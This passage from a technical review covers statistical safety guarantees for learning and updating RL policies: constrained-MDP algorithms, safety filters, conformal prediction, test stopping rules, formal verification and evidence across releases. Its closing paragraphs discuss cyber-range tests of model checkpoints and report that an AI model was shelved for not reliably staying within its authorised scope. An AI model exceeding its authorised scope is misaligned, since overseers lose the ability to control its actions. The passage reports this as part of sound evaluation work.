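*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) turns this into an algorithm called OptPess-LP. It applies to problems with a finite number of states S and actions A, episodes of H steps, and a limit d on expected cost. The designer must supply a starting policy π₀ whose expected cost c₀ is strictly below d. Before each episode, the algorithm does the following:

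1. It counts how often each action has been taken in each state at each step, over all previous episodes. From these records it estimates the transition probabilities, the rewards and the costs.
2. For an action with N observations, it computes an error margin β = √(Z/N). Here Z = ln(16S²AHK/δ), where K is the planned number of episodes and δ the permitted chance of failure.
3. It raises each estimated cost by (1 + HS)β. It also raises each estimated reward by a larger multiple of β, to encourage the learner to try actions it knows little about.
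4. It calculates the raised cost of π₀ in the estimated environment. If this is at least halfway from c₀ to d, it runs π₀ again.
5. Otherwise, it considers every policy whose raised cost is at most d, and runs the one with the highest raised reward.

The amount added to the cost in step 3 includes β for error in the immediate cost and HSβ for errors in the transition probabilities, because each of the S probabilities may be wrong by up to β and the future cost is at most H. If every error is within its margin, the raised cost of any policy is at least its true cost.

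The proof shows why pooling the data is safe. Imagine that each combination of state, action and step has its own pile of K independent outcomes, prepared in advance. Each time a policy takes that action in that state at that step, it receives the next outcome from the pile. The policies affect how many outcomes are drawn from each pile, but not what those outcomes are. Liu and colleagues choose β so that the margins hold for every pile and every possible number of draws. The margins also account for the bias that Nie and colleagues found in adaptively collected averages, because they hold even if the learner stops drawing after unlucky outcomes.

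Because the margins hold for all policies at once, the learner can choose the best of infinitely many policies without introducing selection bias. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it runs has an expected cost of at most d. If the cost counts violations and d = 1 − p_req, each of these policies also has a satisfaction probability of at least p_req.

The drawback is extreme caution. Even in a tiny problem with four states, two actions and five steps, with d = 1, c₀ = 0.5, δ = 5% and 100 million episodes planned, we calculate that the algorithm would run π₀ for at least 5 million episodes before trying anything else. Obstacle Run has 625 combinations of positions and 50 steps. With d = 0.1 and c₀ = 0.05, the learner would need more than 10¹⁷ episodes there to get past π₀. These figures are so large because the algorithm uses worst-case margins, which don't take into account anything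 a designer might know about the task, such as the fact that the agent moves only one cell at a time.

Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, is for cases where nobody knows a strictly safe policy. It requires only knowing that such a policy exists and what its cost is. The algorithm adds a safety margin to the constraint and shrinks the margin over time. This keeps the total violation below a constant however long the learner runs, although violations occur in the early episodes. In this total, episodes under the cost limit can offset episodes over it.

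Both algorithms also rely on the recorded state containing everything that affects the next transition. Suppose pedestrians behave differently when they are in a hurry, but the record contains only their positions. The same recorded state will then lead to different transitions under a policy that operates at rush hour than under one that operates at noon. The transition estimates would therefore depend on the policy, and pooling them would bring back the errors of the pooled count.

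### Continuous states and safety filters

A robot that moves through continuous space almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so it cannot count outcomes state by state. It has to assume that nearby states behave alike. *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point, with larger uncertainty where data are scarce.

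Their algorithm keeps a set of plausible models of the robot's movement, and with probability at least 1 − δ the true one stays in the set throughout. It computes a policy's *pessimistic cost*, which is the highest expected cost under any plausible model. A new policy π joins the safe set if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies

pessimistic cost of π′ + D(π, π′) ≤ d,

where D limits how much the cost can change when the robot switches from π′ to π. The learner first explores within the safe set, choosing policies that lead to the most uncertain states. This shrinks the set of plausible models and lets more policies in. Pursuing reward from the start might trap it in the initial safe set when the best policy lies outside.

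The guarantee requires at least one safe policy at the start, and As and colleagues consider safety without any prior knowledge unrealistic. The movement and the cost must also change smoothly, with known limits on how fast. The random disturbances must be independent and normally distributed, and the true movement must belong to a class of smooth functions with a known limit on its complexity.

The size of D shows how cautious the result can be. Suppose episodes have 50 steps, the cost is at most 1 per step, both smoothness limits are 1 and the disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.1. If two policies' actions differ by only 0.001 in every state, D is about 25 by our calculation, which would use up the whole cost limit in many of the benchmarks discussed earlier. As and colleagues also built a practical version for high-dimensional tasks such as control from camera images. They report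 that it had significantly fewer violations than other methods, which is weaker than the theory's guarantee.

*Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) checks individual actions instead of whole policies. Before each step, a filter predicts the state that the learner's proposed action would lead to. It then looks for a backup plan, a short sequence of actions that obeys the constraints and ends in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe. For a car, this could mean checking that it can still brake to a low speed. The filter allows the learner's action if a backup plan exists and otherwise changes the action as little as possible.

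In the simplest case, the model is perfect, and a system that starts with a safe plan stays safe. After the system takes the plan's first action, the rest of the plan is still valid, and the known controller can extend it by one step. The system therefore always has a safe plan to fall back on, even if the learner's next proposal is unsafe.

For imperfect models, Wabersich and colleagues assume that, with at least a chosen probability, the model error stays within known bounds for all states and actions. Policy updates do not affect this assumption, so the filter works for any learner, and also for a human driver. As with any filter, the certificate does not cover the learner's policy when it runs without the filter.

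The probability applies to each time step separately. If the system obeys the constraint with probability 0.99 at every step, the chance of completing 50 steps without a violation could be as low as 0.5. To guarantee a probability of 0.9 for the whole 50-step episode, the designer needs 0.998 per step (our arithmetic).

### Fresh episodes for every update

A learner can avoid modeling the environment by collecting new episodes before each update and using them to keep the next policy safe. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) proposes an algorithm of this kind, called RL-SGF. "Anytime" here means that training can stop after any update and return a safe policy. The term has a different meaning for confidence sequences, which stay valid however often one checks them.

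Let V(θ) be the expected discounted cost minus its limit, so a policy is safe when V(θ) ≤ 0. Let g be the gradient of V, the direction in which the cost rises fastest. RL-SGF allows a change x to the parameters only if

κ·V(θ) + g·x + |x|²/(2h) ≤ 0,

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1 and h is a step size. Among the permitted changes, it picks the one that promises the most reward. If h is small enough compared with how sharply V can curve, the inequality implies that

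V(θ + x) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(θ).

Each update can therefore use up at most a fraction κ of the remaining slack. If the current policy's expected cost is 2 below the limit and κ = 0.3, the next policy's expected cost is at least 1.4 below it.

The learner does not know V or g, so it runs N episodes of the current policy and estimates both. When the estimated V is negative, Mestres and colleagues prove that the next policy is safe with probability at least 1 − 2δ if N exceeds two thresholds. The one for the gradient is usually the larger:

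N > 2mσ²·ln(m/δ)/M².

Here m is the number of parameters, and σ limits how much one episode can contribute to the estimate of one gradient component. M is roughly the slack left after the update. A similar result allows the learner to recover from a policy slightly over the limit.

In practice these numbers are huge. Suppose a policy has only ten parameters, episodes have 50 steps, each step has a cost of at most 1, the discount factor is 0.99, δ is 1% and M is 1. If each parameter can change the logarithm of an action's probability at a rate of at most 1, the formula requires about 120 million episodes for one update (our arithmetic). If M is 0.1, it requires a hundred times as many. An update therefore requires the most episodes when the policy is near the limit, which is where pursuing reward tends to take it.

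The threshold also depends on the estimates, so the learner cannot calculate N in advance. Mestres and colleagues suggest collecting some episodes, checking the threshold and adding more if necessary. But the inequality behind their result assumes that the number of episodes is fixed beforehand. A designer who checks repeatedly should replace the inequality with a confidence sequence or divide δ among the checks.

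Errors also accumulate over repeated updates, as they do over repeated safety tests. With δ = 1%, the guarantee allows an average of two unsafe policies in 100 updates. To keep the total chance of failure below δ over any number of updates, the designer can give update k a share of

δₖ = 6δ/(π²k²).

The shares add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, where π is the number 3.14…. If δ is 5%, the first update gets about 3% and the hundredth gets about 0.0003%. The number of episodes depends on the share only through its logarithm, so with ten parameters and equal slack, the hundredth update needs about 2.4 times as many episodes as the first (our arithmetic). Howard and colleagues can use the same series to divide their error rate among stretches of time.

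A learner needs fewer new episodes if it reuses old ones. *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025), by the same three researchers, extends the method to episodes from other policies and to several constraints. It also shows how a limit on discounted cost can give a guarantee for the whole episode. Over T steps, every violation has a discounted weight of at least γᵀ, so keeping the expected discounted number of violations to at most γᵀδ keeps the chance of any violation to at most δ. (The published cost formula has a plus sign where this argument needs a minus.) With γ = 0.99, T = 50 and δ = 10%, the limit is about 0.06 (our arithmetic).

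### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a range for the next outcome instead of an estimate of an average. Suppose a developer runs a frozen policy for 99 episodes and ranks them by cost. The next episode is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places in that ranking, so its cost has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th lowest. This requires no model of the environment and no assumption about the shape of the cost distribution.

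The argument requires *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the 100 episodes was equally likely beforehand. Independent episodes from one policy are exchangeable. If the policy is updated just before the last episode, that episode comes from a different policy than the rest, so the orderings may no longer be equally likely. If costs are normally distributed and the update raises them all by one standard deviation, the chance that the last episode's cost stays below the old 90% threshold falls to about 61% (our arithmetic).

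Importance weights can correct the threshold if the developer chose the new policy without using the 99 episodes. The next episode also gets a weight, and the method treats its cost as infinite because that cost is still unknown. If the old episodes each have a weight of 1 and the next one has a weight above 11, the next episode's share of the total weight exceeds 10% and no finite threshold is valid.

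A learner makes this harder because it computes the new policy from the old episodes. *Conformal Prediction under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (Fannjiang and colleagues, 2022) calls this dependence feedback covariate shift. The weights must then reflect how the learner would have behaved if the episodes had come in a different order.

We made up a two-episode example to show the calculation. A robot picks route A or B at random for its first episode. After an episode without a collision, it takes the same route again with probability 0.9, and after a collision, it switches with probability 0.9. Suppose one episode was a collision on A and the other was a run on B without a collision, but nobody recorded the order.

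- If the collision came first, the robot then switched to B, which had a probability of 0.9.
- If the clean run came first, the robot then switched to A, which had a probability of 0.1.

The first choice of route and the outcomes on each route have the same probability in both orders, so they cancel. The clean run therefore came last with probability 0.9, whereas exchangeability would give 0.5. Weighted conformal prediction uses these probabilities instead of equal ones.

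*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (Prinster et al., 2024) extends conformal guarantees to any joint distribution of the data. In principle this covers a learner that updates after every episode, but an exact calculation may have to consider every possible order of the episodes. Eleven episodes have about 40 million orders, and each could require retraining the policy many times. Practical methods therefore need approximations or a simpler learning process.

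*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) avoids reweighting by assuming a limit on how much the environment reacts to a policy update. For example, a robot might predict where pedestrians will walk and plan a path around them. Because the pedestrians respond to the robot, prediction errors measured before an update don't represent the errors after it. The method assumes that if the robot's policy changes by Δ, the pedestrians' paths change by at most βΔ.

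1. The robot runs its current policy and records how far the pedestrians' paths deviate from the predictions. Conformal prediction turns these errors into a radius q.
2. Before an update, the robot widens the radius to r = q + βΔ.
3. It looks for a new policy that is safe wherever the pedestrians walk within r of their predicted paths.
4. It runs the new policy, records new errors and computes a new q.

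Steps 2 and 3 depend on each other, because the radius determines the new policy and the new policy determines Δ. The proof therefore requires the radius to still be large enough after the robot chooses its policy. If it is, and a safe plan exists for that radius, each new episode is safe with probability at least 1 − α. This bound may be wrong, with probability at most δ, because the recorded errors may be unusually small.

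With q = 0.5 metres, β = 2 and a policy change of 0.1, the radius grows to 0.7 metres. If the pedestrians reacted ten times as strongly, it would grow to 2.5 metres, and there might be no safe path along a narrow pavement. The robot could then make smaller updates, but it would have to collect new errors more often. If it sets q to its largest recorded error, it needs 29 episodes per update for 95% confidence that q covers 90% of future episodes under the same policy (our arithmetic).

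### How the guarantees compare

The table compares one method from each approach.

| Method | Main assumptions | Data needed | Source of caution | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence sequence for the pooled count | Outcomes between 0 and 1 | Every episode counts; no extra runs | Intervals about 50% wider than for a single look | At all times, the interval contains the average p over past policies, with probability 1 − α |
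| OptPess-LP | Fixed environment, few states, complete state records, a known strictly safe policy | Reuses all episodes, but needs many visits to each state and action | Worst-case errors in all transitions at once | Every policy it runs has an expected cost within the limit, with probability 1 − δ overall |
| RL-SGF | A safe or nearly safe start, known limits on how sharply cost curves | New episodes for every update, more near the limit | Small steps and worst-case sampling error | The next policy has an expected cost within the limit, with probability 1 − 2δ |
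| Conformal prediction with a widened radius | A known limit on how strongly people react, and a feasible safe plan | New calibration episodes for every update | The radius grows with the size of the update | The next episode is safe with probability 1 − α, with confidence 1 − δ in that statement |

The confidence sequence assumes the least, but it alone gives no assurance about the current policy. It is still useful when the constraint is on total harm. For example, an insurer who pays for every collision during training needs the average over all the policies.

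The other methods assess a policy before it has run, so they need assumptions that the data cannot fully check. For example, pedestrians' behaviour around slow robots does not establish β for fast ones. If the designer sets β too low, the mistake may become apparent only when the robot runs the new policy, but setting it very high to be safe may keep the robot from ever finding a permissible update.

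Only the widened radius accounts for people who react to the policy. OptPess-LP could in principle include their reactions in its list of states, but the number of states would grow quickly, and the method already needed more data than was feasible to collect for a five-by-five grid. A safety filter would probably be more practical for such a robot if engineers can bound the model error and find a reliable backup manoeuvre, such as stopping. The filter would also have to account for pedestrians' reactions, because a pedestrian can still walk into a stopped robot.

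## Testing a policy after it has stopped changing

Counting episodes gives a valid estimate once the policy is frozen and the environment is fixed, but the developer still has to decide when to stop counting and how long to rely on the result.

### When to stop

The verification loop that Belzner and Wirsing used for their frozen tests takes the parameters θ and sets both counts to zero.

1. It runs one episode and adds it to the satisfying count s or the violating count v.
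2. It computes the confidence c that p(θ) exceeds p_req from the Beta formula.
3. If c has reached the required confidence, the policy passes. If 1 − c has reached it, the policy fails. Otherwise the loop runs another episode.

In Particle Dance, p_req was 0.85 and the required confidence 0.98. After n episodes without a violation, c is 1 − 0.85ⁿ⁺¹, so 24 clean episodes are enough to pass. A policy whose true p is exactly 0.85 has a 2% chance of such a run. If it has a violation, it gets further chances later (our arithmetic):

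| Violations so far | Episodes needed to pass | Chance that a policy with p = 0.85 has passed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 36 | 3.2% |
| 2 | 47 | 4.1% |
| 3 | 57 | 4.8% |

The chance keeps growing with every later look, and only the cap of 1,000 episodes limits it. A policy just below 0.85 has almost the same chances.

Belzner and Wirsing intended the required confidence to keep the rate of false results to 2%. It does so on average over their prior. If the tested policies had values of p spread evenly between 0 and 1, at most 2% of the passes would be wrong, however often the loop checked the results. But a learner does not produce such a spread. SNES works close to the limit, so many of the policies it submits probably have values of p at which false passes are most common.

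A developer can avoid the problem by fixing the number of episodes in advance. A test of exactly 100 episodes that allows up to seven violations passes a policy at the limit 1.2% of the time, and a policy with a true p of 0.95 about 87% of the time. The loop can use fewer episodes, passing the better policy within 57 episodes about 73% of the time, but it produces more false passes (our arithmetic). A confidence sequence would also control the error rate while allowing early stopping.

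### Rare violations

A requirement of 0.85 is low for anything dangerous. For rarer violations, Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, give the tightest standard bound for a fixed number of test episodes n. If k of them violate the constraint, the upper limit ε on the violation rate solves

Σ C(n,j)·εʲ·(1−ε)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to k,

where C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j episodes out of n. The limit holds with confidence 1 − δ. With no violations, the equation reduces to (1−ε)ⁿ = δ. To show at 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 1 in 1,000, a developer needs 2,995 clean episodes, or roughly 3 divided by the rate. A rate of 1 in a million takes about 3 million episodes. At a minute each, the first test lasts about two days and the second nearly six years (our arithmetic).

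Such a test also rejects many good policies. One that violates the constraint once in 2,000 episodes is twice as safe as required, but has only a 22% chance of completing 2,995 episodes without a violation. If a developer responds to a single violation by extending the test to about 4,740 episodes, the length of a test designed to allow one, the false-pass rate for a policy exactly at the limit rises from 5% to about 7.6% (our arithmetic), because the policy gets two chances to pass. The developer should choose the longer test at the outset.

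Setting test data aside also leaves less for training, as with Seldonian algorithms. Pick-to-Learn, a method from Paccagnan and colleagues, avoids this split. It trains a controller on a few recorded cases, finds the case the controller handles worst, adds it to the training data and trains again. The fewer cases it ends up using, the stronger the guarantee for new cases.

The guarantee assumes that the recorded cases are independent and come from one distribution. Records of wind gusts suit this assumption because the controller doesn't affect the wind. Complete episodes are less suitable because the policy helps produce them. A developer would have to record the starting conditions and disturbances instead and replay them in a simulator for each new controller.

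### Proofs and counterexamples

A formal proof covers every starting state, including ones that a random test would almost never reach. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) constructs such proofs for policies that are decision trees. A tree chooses an action by checking a series of thresholds, such as whether a pole is leaning more than two degrees to the left. These checks divide the possible states into boxes, and the policy takes the same action everywhere in a box.

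1. The verifier begins with the set of all starting states and cuts it along the tree's thresholds.
2. It moves each piece forward by one step, using the known equations of the environment, and encloses the result in a shape that may be slightly too large.
3. It repeats this for 200 steps or until a piece touches the unsafe region.

If no piece touches the unsafe region, then no starting state leads to a violation within 200 steps. A piece that does touch it may be a false alarm, because the shapes include states the system cannot reach, so the verifier can reject a safe policy.

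König and colleagues used a verifier to check six policies for balancing a pole on a cart, all with nearly perfect average rewards. The verifier could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. One policy failed from only 12 of 100 million randomly sampled starting states. By our arithmetic, a test of 1,000 episodes has about a 0.01% chance of finding such a failure, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 25 million episodes.

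König and colleagues' claim that a probabilistic guarantee is never enough for safety-critical uses seems too strong. A failure rate of one in eight million episodes may pose less risk than the difference between a real cart and the equations that describe it in the proof.

### Using a proof to repair a policy

When a proof fails, VESPA traces the violating states back to the earlier states they arose from, starts half of the new training episodes there, and verifies the retrained policy. König and colleagues tried this on a version of mountain car in which the car had to reach the hilltop within 200 steps. The verifier could not prove that any of the 12 original policies would succeed from every starting position. After at most five rounds of retraining, it proved success in 53 of 60 runs.

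The counterexamples may not be the only reason retraining succeeded. Ordinary retraining followed by the same verification succeeded in 46 of 60 runs. Each of these runs had a counterpart that used counterexamples and had the same original policy and random seed. In 11 pairs only the run with counterexamples ended in a proof, and in 4 pairs only the run without them did. Chance could explain this difference (p is about 0.12, by our calculation). When both runs in a pair succeeded, retraining with counterexamples took an average of 2.2 rounds, compared with 2.7 for ordinary retraining.

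Pole balancing was harder. The average number of steps the verifier could prove safe rose from 64 to at least 93, but no run reached 200. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of 48 runs.

Retraining until a policy passes would undermine a statistical test, as explained earlier. A sound verifier, however, has a false-pass rate of zero for its model, so a proof on the fiftieth attempt is as reliable as one on the first. The developer can also train on the verifier's counterexamples without spoiling later checks. If the verifier has a bug, though, repeated retraining might find policies that pass because of it.

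A proof is also only as reliable as the model it assumes. König and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires known dynamics and covers a limited number of steps, so a proof for 200 steps does not cover what happens at step 201.

### Checking a learned certificate

Some proofs use a safety certificate instead of following the policy step by step. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a certificate as a function h of the state such that every state with h ≥ 0 obeys the constraint, and from every such state, some choice of controls keeps h ≥ 0 from then on.

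Consider a car travelling toward a wall at speed v, at a distance x from it, with brakes that can slow it at a rate a. We can use

h = x − v²/(2a),

the distance left over after braking to a stop. If h is at least zero, the car has not hit the wall. Under full braking, x shrinks at rate v and the stopping distance shrinks at the same rate, so h stays constant and the car remains safe. With brakes of 5 m/s², a car travelling at 10 m/s needs 10 metres.

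For systems with many dimensions, engineers often train a neural network to serve as h. The trained network is only a candidate, because it may have the required properties at the states in its training data but not elsewhere. If an engineer tests it at 2,995 random states where h = 0 and finds a suitable control at each, the same calculation as before shows, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 in 1,000 such states lack one. This bound applies to randomly chosen states, and a policy that pursues reward might keep steering toward one of the exceptions.

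Extending the result to every state requires a limit on how sharply the conditions can change between samples. Chen, Shang and colleagues (2023) assume such a limit in *Data-Driven Safe Controller Synthesis for Deterministic Systems*. They compute a controller and its certificate from one set of samples, then count violations of the certificate's conditions in a second, independent set. Their bound combines this count with the number of samples in the first set that determined the solution. In a room-heating example, their method needed far fewer samples than earlier methods. But the number needed generally grows exponentially with the system's dimension, and sampling still leaves a small chance that the conclusion is wrong.

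A system may still be safe even if the search for a certificate fails. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) explains that barrier certificates, a common type, are usually sufficient for safety but not necessary. It also warns that when engineers estimate a model from data, the gap between the model and the real system is hard to quantify.

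As with the safety filters described earlier, a developer can replace the policy without repeating the proof if a filter enforces the certificate. But the proof holds only for the system it assumes, which here is a car on a dry road. Suppose a wet road reduces the car's braking to 4 m/s². At 10 m/s, the car now needs 12.5 metres to stop, but the old certificate still allows it to wait to brake until it is 10 metres from the wall, so it hits the wall at about 4.5 m/s (our arithmetic).

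### New patients

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) measured what happens to frozen policies when the environment changes. The policies recommend insulin doses and meals for simulated people with diabetes. The researchers trained each policy on one patient, with separate policies for different age groups and types of diabetes, and then tested it on patients it had never encountered. Test episodes lasted seven simulated days, compared with one in training, which may account for some of the difference between training and test results.

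Two of their measures were the share of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL and a risk index that penalises dangerous highs and lows. The targets were more than 80% of the time in range and a risk index below 5. The table covers four of the eight algorithms.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
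|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patient, but none met either target on the new patients. PCPO's results hardly changed, only because they were already poor.

More episodes with the training patient would not have revealed the problem, because they would have reduced uncertainty only about that patient, and the developer needed to know about a population. In estimating safety across a population, each patient counts as one observation, however many days the simulation runs. If a policy is safe for all nine randomly chosen patients, it could still be unsafe for up to 28% of the population at 95% confidence. Reducing that figure to 10% takes 29 patients without a failure (our arithmetic).

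Kwon and colleagues also tested a shield that predicts blood glucose for the next two hours and discourages doses that look dangerous. It adapts its predictions to each patient's recent history. For type 2 patients with insulin pumps, it raised time in range under CPO by 13.5 percentage points, to 95.1%. The gains were smaller for most other combinations of patients and algorithms, and the shield sometimes made glucose levels more variable among patients without pumps.

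The shield has its own guarantee. If, with probability 1 − α, the predicted glucose is no more than ε too high, then raising the alarm threshold by ε prevents dangerously low glucose with at least that probability. Here the danger level was 70 mg/dL and the threshold was 80, a margin of 10. But α also depends on the patients, and Kwon and colleagues warn that an unannounced meal or acute stress may invalidate the predictions. The guarantee also applies only to doses the shield permits, and other doses remain possible, though the shield makes them less likely.

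### Forecasting a test result

If the environment changes gradually, a developer can try to predict when a policy will stop meeting its requirement. In *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2020) estimate how a policy would have performed in each past episode, fit a curve to those estimates and extend it into the future. They get the estimates by reweighting data from other policies, a step a developer can skip if they have been running the frozen policy itself.

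In an invented example, a robot's satisfaction probability starts at 0.95 and falls by 0.005 a week as its motors age. The developer runs 500 test episodes a week for ten weeks. Pooling all 5,000 episodes gives an estimate of about 0.93, with a margin of error of 0.007 either way, but the true value is 0.905 in week ten and will be 0.855 by week 20. Fitting a straight line to the weekly results gives the right forecast for week 20 on average, but its margin of error is 0.037, about five times as wide (our arithmetic). The developer therefore could not tell whether the robot would still meet a safety requirement of 0.85 in week 20.

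The forecast weights old data very differently than a sliding window does. In this example, it gives week ten's result a weight of 0.89 and week one's a weight of −0.69. A better result in week one lowers the forecast because it implies a steeper decline since then.

The Seldonian safety test in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) uses the safety data to forecast how the candidate and the existing policy will perform. The candidate replaces the existing policy only if the lower limit of its forecast is above the upper limit of the existing policy's. Both forecasts are necessary because the existing policy may be getting worse too.

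The method assumes that every policy's performance follows a smooth curve of a known general form. Slow change in the environment alone does not guarantee this. Chandak and colleagues prove a bound on how much performance can change from one episode to the next. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, and a total change of only 0.001 in the transition probabilities from any state, the bound allows the return to shift by as much as 9.9 in one episode (our arithmetic), when the largest possible return is 100. The method also does not cover sudden breaks, such as damage to the robot, or environments that react to the policy, for example when running wears out the motors.

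### Carrying evidence from one release to the next

Driverless-car companies update their software repeatedly while their cars accumulate mileage. Suppose the requirement is fewer than one serious crash per million kilometres, which takes about 3 million kilometres without a serious crash to establish at 95% confidence. A company reaches that total with ten successive releases, each driven for 300,000 kilometres. The combined record supports the claim only for the average of the ten releases. The current release's own mileage is only enough to establish a rate below one serious crash per 100,000 kilometres. If its true rate were one per 200,000, five times the limit, it would still have a 22% chance of completing its 300,000 kilometres without a serious crash (our arithmetic).

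Restarting the safety estimate from zero after every update would discard useful information, especially when the update is minor, such as a change to the colour of a warning light. *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) develops conservative Bayesian arguments for using past operation as evidence. These arguments start from a limited prior belief and assume the worst case for everything that belief does not specify.

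A simple version shows how this can carry evidence across an update. Let b be the highest acceptable crash rate and a some lower rate. The developer believes with probability θ that the new release's rate is at most a. After the release has driven n clean kilometres, the least favourable prior consistent with this belief puts probability θ at exactly a and the rest just above b. The confidence that the rate is acceptable is then at least

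θe⁻ᵃⁿ / (θe⁻ᵃⁿ + (1−θ)e⁻ᵇⁿ).

The old release's record helps set θ, the prior probability that the new release's rate is at most one per 10 million kilometres. Suppose the old release drove 30 million clean kilometres, which gives 95% confidence that its own rate was at most one per 10 million. If the developer is also 95% sure that the update made nothing worse, θ is at least 0.95 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.90. The new release then needs about 830,000 clean kilometres, instead of 3 million, to reach 95% confidence in a rate below one per million.

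The required distance depends heavily on the second 95%, the developer's confidence that the update was harmless. If that confidence is only 80%, the requirement rises to about 2 million kilometres. At 50% it is about 3.5 million, more than starting again with the ordinary test, because the calculation uses the worst case for the remaining 50% (our arithmetic). Engineers may be able to justify 95% for a small, well-understood change. For a retrained neural network, whose behaviour may have changed anywhere, it is hard to see what could justify that confidence without new tests.

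Recordings of the old release can supply some of the evidence. Suppose each release is deterministic, and the developer replays 3,000 violation-free episodes of the old release to see what the new one would have done. Until the two choose differently, their episodes are identical, so the new release can violate the constraint only if it departs from the old one or the old one would have violated it too. If the new release agrees at every step of all 3,000 episodes, the old limit of 1 in 1,000 on the violation rate applies to it too. If it departs in 30 of them, the limit rises to about 1.4% (our arithmetic), and the developer has to test what happens after those departures. The recordings must not have influenced the update. The method works poorly if every steering angle changes by a tiny amount, because every episode then counts as a departure.

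### Small declines that add up

Regulators of medical software may compare each update with the version in use. In a non-inferiority test, the new version passes if the data show that it is worse by no more than a chosen margin. The margin is necessary because no finite test can show that two versions are exactly equal.

*Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies how repeated approvals of this kind can lead to a gradual decline. In our illustration, a program detects 90% of tumours, the margin is two percentage points, and the test uses about 2,800 patients with tumours for each version. The test approves an equally good update 80% of the time and one that is two points worse 5% of the time. It approves an update that is one point worse about a third of the time, which seems reasonable for such a small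 loss.

Each approved update becomes the standard for the next comparison. If a developer proposes 30 updates, each one point worse than the version in use, the detection rate falls to about 82%, even if no approved update exceeds the margin. If the regulator instead compares every update with the original version, the rate ends at about 88% (our arithmetic). The regulator also has to limit the number of attempts, as with any repeated test.

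### Checkpoints of frontier models

Developers of large language models save checkpoints, which are copies of a model from different points in its training. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the model tries to attack. The earlier checkpoint completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts and the later one in 6 of 10.

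Chance could easily explain the doubled success rate, even though it looks like a clear increase in a dangerous capability. By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would occur about 37% of the time if the two checkpoints were equally capable. The 95% intervals are roughly 7–65% for the earlier checkpoint and 26–88% for the later one. Detecting a true rise from 30% to 60% with 80% probability would take about 40 attempts per checkpoint (our arithmetic).

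Such small samples cannot show that a capability has stayed the same either. Even if the earlier checkpoint had failed all ten attempts, its true success rate could have been as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Anyone applying that result to the later checkpoint would also need reason to believe that the additional training had not raised the rate.

In September 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, instead of releasing it to the public in October as planned. In internal tests, the new model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. However extensively OpenAI had tested GPT-6 Astra, it had to test the new model directly to measure how often it exceeded that scope.
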